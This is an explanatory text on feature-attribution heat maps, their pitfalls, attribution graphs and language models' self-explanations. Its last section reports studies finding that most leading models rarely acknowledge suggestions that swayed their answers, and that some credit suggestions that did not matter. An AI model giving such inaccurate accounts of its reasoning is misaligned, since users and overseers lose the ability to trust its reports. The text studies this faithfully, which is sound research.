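Even faithful scores can mislead when drawn as a heat map. Suppose a method gives "good" a score of 0.4, "mood" 0.8 and "woman" −0.6, and the tokenizer splits "hummed" into two pieces that score 0.5 each. A common way to colour the text is to divide each word's score by the largest absolute score. The table shows the resulting colour strengths, with a minus sign for the colour that marks opposing words.

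| Word | Pieces added | Largest piece | Largest piece, sign dropped | Pieces added, negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 40% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| mood | 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| woman | −60% | −75% | 75% | 0% |
| hummed | 100% | 63% | 63% | 100% |

"Hummed" is the darkest word if we add the scores of its pieces, but only the third darkest if we use the larger score. If the map ignores the sign of each score, "woman" looks like stronger support for the good-mood answer than "hummed" does, although "woman" counted against that answer. If we set negative scores to zero, "woman" looks irrelevant.

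Dividing by the largest score also hides how large the scores are. If they were all a hundred times smaller, the map would look the same, so a question where no word mattered much can get as vivid a map as any other. One very large score makes the other words look faint. If [SEP] scored 5, "hummed" would fade from 100% to 20% and "good" from 40% to 8%. Using the same scale for every question makes the maps comparable, but some will be nearly blank.

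Few people can read a thousand coloured tokens, so long texts also require a choice about how to group tokens. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool that adds up token scores over words, sentences or paragraphs and rescales the colours. A sentence of 30 tokens that score 0.05 each then gets 1.5, while a five-token sentence with one token at 0.9 and four at 0.05 gets 1.1. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments can look more important than their scores imply, though they found this wasn't a major problem in their examples.

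### Conclusions from five maps

A pattern that appears in a few heat maps may not hold for the rest of the dataset. In *Applying Multilingual Models to Question Answering (QA)*, San Joaquin and Skubacz (2022) trained a classifier on top of BERT to decide whether a document contains the answer to a question. They applied integrated gradients to only five random examples of each class because they lacked the computing power for more. In these examples, full stops and commas were often among the most important tokens for "answerable", and question marks and dashes for "unanswerable".

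Five examples can't establish how common this pattern is. Even if all five had shown it, it might hold for little more than half of the dataset, because a pattern present in 55% of the dataset appears in all five of five random examples about 5% of the time.

San Joaquin and Skubacz then ran a better test, replacing every full stop with a question mark and every comma with a dash in answerable examples that the classifier had got right. The classifier's confidence fell on many of them, and its answer changed on some. This is evidence that the classifier is sensitive to punctuation, but a text full of misplaced question marks is also very unusual, which may itself have lowered confidence. Replacing an equal number of low-scoring tokens would have shown how much of the drop came from altering the text at all.

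### What one score per word leaves out

A heat map has one number for each word, so it can't show how the words combine, as the "hummed" and "smiled" example illustrated. It also can't show what the model did with a word, such as whether it reasoned about causes or matched keywords.

A heat map scores only the words in the text, so it can't show that a word's absence decided the answer. Suppose a model chooses the good mood unless the premise contains a sign of distress, such as "sobbed" or "trembled". It chooses the good mood on the humming question, and its output would be the same if [MASK] replaced every word of the premise. With the masked premise as the baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values therefore give the premise words a total of zero, even though the model made its choice because the premise contains no sign of distress.

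### The impossibility theorem

People often read a positive score as a sign that increasing a feature would raise the output, and a zero score as a sign that the feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither conclusion follows in general for methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the average output over the baseline.
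- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Both Shapley values and integrated gradients have these properties. With a single feature, it is easy to see what goes wrong. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0. By completeness, the score must be f(1) − f(0), so it can't depend on what the model does anywhere else. Here are four invented models:

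| f(x) up to x = 0.8 | f(x) above x = 0.8 | Score | Effect of a small increase from x = 1 | Gradient at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | 1 | output rises | 1 |
| 1.5x | 2 − x | 1 | output falls | −1 |
| 1.25x | 1 | 1 | no change | 0 |
| −0.25x | x − 1 | 0 | output rises | 1 |

The first three models get the same score but each respond differently to the increase. The fourth gets a score of zero, although it is as sensitive as the first. The plain gradient correctly shows how each of the four models responds.

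The theorem covers any number of features. A user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near x, for example that its output rises with a feature or that it falls, and sees only the attribution scores. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its scores,

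```
specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity
```

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around x and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions like those in the table, which neural networks of reasonable size can represent. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for discrete inputs that can take more than a few values.

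We can make a similar argument for words without the theorem. Shapley values with [MASK] as the replacement depend only on the model's outputs for the original text and for versions of it with some words masked. Two models can agree on all of those texts, and so have identical Shapley maps, but still give opposite answers when "sobbed" replaces "hummed".

#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about the worst model in a class, and a trained network may behave better. For example, when Ye and colleagues tested RoBERTa with edited questions, integrated gradients predicted its responses better than always guessing the more common outcome.

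Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then tried to predict from the attribution scores whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. They didn't test any text models.

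Some questions remain answerable. If the model is linear, most methods recover its behaviour correctly. The gradient works for any smooth model if the change is small enough. For everything else, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. Suppose the output can't change more than L times as fast as the feature. With n random inputs within a distance δ, the probability of detecting an effect of size ε is

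```
1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ
```

and there are no false alarms. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect the effect 92% of the time. The number grows very quickly with the number of features, and for ten features together Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs. For the humming question, though, someone who wants to know how BERT responds to other verbs can simply try twenty of them.

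### How people see the colours

Readers also interpret a heat map through their own expectations. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd-workers 150 sentences from reviews, coloured with random scores. The workers rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. If people read only the colour, no other property of the word should affect their ratings.

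Colour had by far the largest effect, but several other things mattered too:

- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, probably because people considered what they themselves would rely on.
- Words in long sentences got lower ratings.
- Ratings drifted upwards over the course of the experiment.

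One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because they didn't see why a full stop would matter. A reader like that could easily overlook a shortcut such as the article "a" in a heat map of a COPA question, because the word is short and carries no sentiment.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study in German with a fact-checking task, and again in English with real integrated-gradients scores. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. The other effects were less consistent, and sentiment had an effect only in the first. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found that colouring the words next to a word changes how important that word looks, and they question whether maps should show scores word by word.

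Bar charts solve part of the problem. When Schuff and colleagues drew a bar for each word instead of colouring it, the effect of word length disappeared. Adjusting the colours to correct for people's biases removed the drift over time but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Most of the other biases remained after both changes.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations improve such predictions. Their participants, 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, predicted a model's outputs first without explanations and then with them, so any improvement should come from the explanations. In one version of the test, they predicted outputs for new inputs. In the other, they saw an explanation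 for one input and predicted the output for an edited version of it. The model was wrong on half of the examples, so knowing the right answer didn't help.

One model classified film reviews and the other predicted people's incomes from a table of facts about them. LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points on the income data but by only 0.99 on the reviews. None of the five explanation methods produced a clear improvement on text, but the 95% margin of error for LIME on text was about 9.6 points either way, so a useful gain is still possible.

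One of the edited reviews shows how LIME can fail. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME gave every word it listed a weight below 0.04, which suggests that no single word mattered much. Changing "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid" made the prediction negative. LIME had scored the three original words but could not have scored their replacements, because they were not in the original review.

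Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a model's prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants predicted the model's output more accurately when they rated the explanations higher. On text, LIME had the highest average rating of the five methods, though it raised participants' accuracy by only about one point. Readers' ratings of a map are therefore a poor measure of whether it helps them.

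### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods will probably produce different maps for the humming question. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution at work, and 84% had encountered disagreements between methods.

They then compared six methods on several models, including an LSTM that sorts news by topic. For each pair of methods, they took each method's top 11 words and counted how many were in the same position in both lists. For most pairs, fewer than 10% were.

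This measure makes the disagreement look worse than it is. If one method puts a full stop first and otherwise ranks the words as another does, every later word moves down one place, so the two lists share 10 of their 11 words but none in the same position. When Krishna and colleagues ignored position and counted only shared words, gradients and gradient × input had an overlap of 61%. We would expect 25% from random lists, since 11 words is about a quarter of an average text.

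Attribution methods can also disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. On tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution.

How people choose between conflicting maps is more worrying. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which one they would rely on. In 33% of cases they chose a method because of its theory or because it was newer, and in 32% because its explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours the most plausible map, whether or not it is faithful. Of the fourteen participants who said they encountered disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve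 the disagreement, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods agree about them. This could make explanations less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The training also changes the model, so it can't settle a disagreement about a model already in use.

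### Is attribution worth the trouble?

Some critics doubt that attribution is useful in practice. A heat map describes one input, so it shows little about how the model will behave on very different ones. To find out which features go with which behaviour, one could instead look at how the model handles a set of test examples. COPA gives this argument some support, since researchers found the cue "a" by counting words rather than by looking at maps.

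A test on images seems to support the critics as well. Researchers trained image classifiers to respond to a planted trigger, such as a small patch, and checked whether 16 methods from the Captum library highlighted it. They measured the average distance between each map and a perfect map of the trigger. Most methods usually came closer to the perfect map than an edge detector did, but only the occlusion method from 2013 consistently came closer than a blank map.

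A blank map is surprisingly hard to beat on this measure. Suppose the trigger covers 4% of the image and a perfect map has 1 there and 0 everywhere else. A blank map then has an average error of 0.04. Another map gives 1 to half of the trigger, 0 to the other half and 0.05 to every pixel outside it. Its error is 0.02 from the missed half plus 0.048 from the background, or 0.068. The blank map wins, although anyone looking at the other map would find the trigger at once. The test therefore shows that most maps contain a lot of stray colour, but not that they are useless.

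Tenney and colleagues accept that most attribution methods don't predict the causal effect of a change to the input, but they recommend using the maps to decide where to look and what to edit. In one of their examples, a language model whose prompt contains a few sample dish recommendations suggests quiche to someone who can't eat eggs. The map highlights a line in one of the samples, and next to that line the developer notices that the sample mistakenly recommends onion soup to someone who dislikes onions. The developer corrects the sample and runs the prompt again.

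In another example, the map for a wrong answer to a maths problem was spread evenly over the earlier steps. The developer guessed that the notation was interfering with the model's answer and removed it. The new map concentrated on the right numbers, but the answer was still wrong. The developer could learn this only by running the model, because the better-looking map did not indicate a better answer.

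Both examples are illustrations rather than controlled tests. Critics mainly ask whether people find problems faster with heat maps than by reading test examples. A direct comparison would need two groups of developers to look for the same planted faults, one with maps and one without.

### Graphs of a model's internal steps

Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A heat map could colour "capital", "state" and "Dallas" in this prompt. It could not colour "Texas", even if the model identified the state first, because the word isn't in the prompt.

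Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to look for such intermediate steps in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, starts by training a substitute for the small networks between the model's attention steps. The substitute has 30 million features. Each is active only occasionally, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, the graph shows which features strengthened or weakened which others, and which led to the output.

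For the Dallas prompt, the graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to lead to "Austin". It also has a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both reasoning and a shortcut.

The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and changed the model's output to other state capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones changed the output to "Sacramento". These results are much stronger evidence of an intermediate step than a heat map of the input could provide.

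But the method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and the graph puts the differences into error terms that no one can interpret. The researchers also name and group the features by hand, so a plausible story can mislead them just as a plausible heat map can.

The original graphs also treat the model's attention weights as fixed, so, like the constant-weight rule for relevance, they don't explain those weights. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain them.

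Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for several popular models with public weights. To apply it to a fine-tuned BERT, a researcher would first have to train a suitable substitute, which is far more work than computing a heat map.

### Asking the model what it relied on

Unlike BERT, a generative model can explain its choice in words. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate such explanations are when a prompt includes a suggested answer. They told each model to end its response by naming any information it had relied on.

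To find out whether a suggestion had mattered, they removed it and sampled four new answers. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four tries without the suggestion. They counted it as not influential if the model still gave that answer at least three times, or had not followed the suggestion originally.

Nine of eleven leading models acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. The other two acknowledged them more often but also credited suggestions that had made no difference.

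| Model | Credits influential suggestions | Credits suggestions that made no difference | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions, so guessing gives 0.50. All eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more favourable results. Seeing a model's explanations of its answers helped other models predict what it would do in similar cases, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, because an explanation can describe a model's usual criteria well enough to predict its next answer and still omit the hint that decided the answer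 being explained.

A model can also propose a change to the input that should reverse its answer. Anyone can test the proposal by running the model on the changed input. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that larger models are much better at proposing changes that work, with a correlation of 0.87 between model size and success rate.

None of this requires the model to observe its own computation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that genuine introspection is unlikely. It also argues that existing faithfulness tests are poorly suited to these explanations, because the same model can give different answers and explanations each time it runs. Zhou and colleagues partly address this variation by sampling several answers, and they define influence only by the model's behaviour.

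They also showed that training can make the statements more accurate. They fine-tuned four open models on the models' own responses, changing only the final statement so that it matched the measured influence. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90 across the models. Training a model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning brought the reasoning's balanced accuracy to 0.74, but that of the final statement, which users see, stayed at 0.50. Models trained only on users' suggestions became worse at reporting the influence of other information.
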